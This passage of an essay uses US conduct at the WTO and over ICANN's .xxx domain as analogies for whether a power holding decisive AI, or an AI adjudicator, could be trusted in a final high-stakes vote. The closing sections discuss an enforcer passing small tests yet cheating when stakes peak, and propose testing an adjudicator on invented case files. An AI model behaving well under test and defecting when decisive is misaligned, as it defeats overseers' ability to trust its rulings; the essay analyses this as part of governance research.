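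The complaint may be sincere, and judges who exceed their mandate are a real danger in any such system. An outsider could test its sincerity by counting how many of the 56 examples helped the United States, since a government that objected to overreach on principle would also list cases that had helped it. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a decision restating many of the limits the United States wanted, but the United States rejected the draft as insufficient.

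The WTO has no appeal judges, so a government that loses a case can suspend the ruling indefinitely by appealing. In January 2026, in a case brought by China, a panel found that American tax credits for clean energy broke WTO rules. The United States appealed on 24 February, according to South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026). The Daily Star's *US appeals WTO ruling in dispute by China over clean energy subsidies* notes that the Trump administration had by then cut back much of the climate law that created the credits. The United States therefore had less to lose by complying than when China brought the case, but it still appealed. The USTR said the ruling underscored its doubts about whether the WTO could regulate trade in a world of severe imbalances.

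The American record also includes compliance. According to the April statements, the United States revoked its anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties on South Korean washing machines in 2019, as an earlier ruling had required. After losing a dispute over Japanese steel in 2001, it changed how it calculated some duties, but in April 2026 it was still telling members that it would consult Congress about the rest. An auditor who counted only open refusals would miss this 25-year delay.

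This episode shows that a dominant power can disable a court without openly disobeying it. The United States used a veto that every member has, so it would pass a test of whether it followed the procedure. The groups would need to ensure that no single member could keep the seats of the enforcer's judges vacant, perhaps by having each judge stay in office until a successor arrived.

The WTO also shows that outsiders can respond. Some members have agreed to resolve appeals between themselves by arbitration, so they can still get a second hearing. That works in trade because those members can keep doing business with each other under their own rules. A restraint that bound only groups B and C wouldn't work, because A could settle the galaxy while they held back.

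### Control of internet names

The United States has also given up control it could have kept over the internet's root zone, the master list that computers use to find top-level domains such as .com and .fr. From 1998, ICANN, a Californian non-profit, coordinated the naming system under agreements with the US Department of Commerce, which had to authorise changes to the list. The government originally planned to end its role by 2000.

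The most revealing dispute was over .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography. ICANN's board voted in June 2005 to start negotiating a contract for it. American conservative groups campaigned against the domain, and in August a senior Commerce Department official wrote to ICANN asking for more time and mentioning nearly 6,000 letters and emails of concern. ICANN delayed, and its board rejected the domain in 2006 and again in 2007. Other governments had also objected, so the letter may not have decided the matter.

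The applicant asked for an independent review. In 2010 the panel concluded, by two votes to one, that ICANN had not applied neutral, objective and fair documented policy. ICANN then approved the domain, and .xxx entered the root zone in 2011 even though the American government still had reservations.

Fixed criteria and outside review therefore worked in the end, though they took years. But the Commerce Department only had to write to an organisation that knew who authorised its work, and never had to refuse a change to the root zone. If the official had telephoned instead, outsiders might have had little evidence of pressure. An enforcer's rulings could show just as little evidence of pressure if applicants and officials learned what it wanted before any case was decided.

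In 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would hand over its role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body replaced it. Four American states sued to stop the transfer, but a judge refused to block it, and the contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016. The United States received no comparable control in return.

The United States still gave up fairly little in the transfer. ICANN remained in California under American law, and the condition kept the system away from rival governments that wanted more say. Foreign anger over American surveillance, which Edward Snowden had revealed in 2013, also made the old arrangement hard to defend. The case is good evidence that a dominant power can release an administrative control when the recipient suits it and keeping control has become embarrassing, but we can infer little from it about whether that power would hand over the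 only machines able to stop a starship.

### From small rulings to the final vote

Good conduct in small matters may not predict good conduct in large ones. Suppose the enforcer accepts a ruling against it whenever the ruling costs less than its reputation for fairness is worth. If it accepts one that costs $10 billion, outsiders learn that it values its reputation at more than $10 billion. An enforcer that valued its reputation at $1 trillion could pass every test for a century and still cheat in a final vote that it valued at $100 trillion.

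The enforcer's reputation for fairness may also become less useful to it as the deliberation nears its end. A fair ruling in the tenth year of a century-long deliberation helps the enforcer for the ninety years that remain, but a fair final vote earns trust that the enforcer may no longer need. Outsiders would therefore learn more from early tests that require it to give up something valuable than from a long run of tests that require little sacrifice. Before the deliberation began, they could ask the enforcer to let judges it had not chosen rule on its most valuable AI project, and see whether it closed the project when they told it to.

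In all three American episodes, as with Intelsat, the United States still needed other countries' cooperation. So even if the enforcer had a perfect record from before it gained a decisive lead in AI, it would have earned that record in a different position.

Outsiders could test an AI adjudicator before it made the decision that matters most. They could give it thousands of invented case files in which the future of the galaxy depended on a disputed ballot, swap which plans benefited, and check whether its rulings changed. Nobody can test a government this way, so the tests would not cover the government that owned the data centres, which might be able to overrule the adjudicator when the real decision came.
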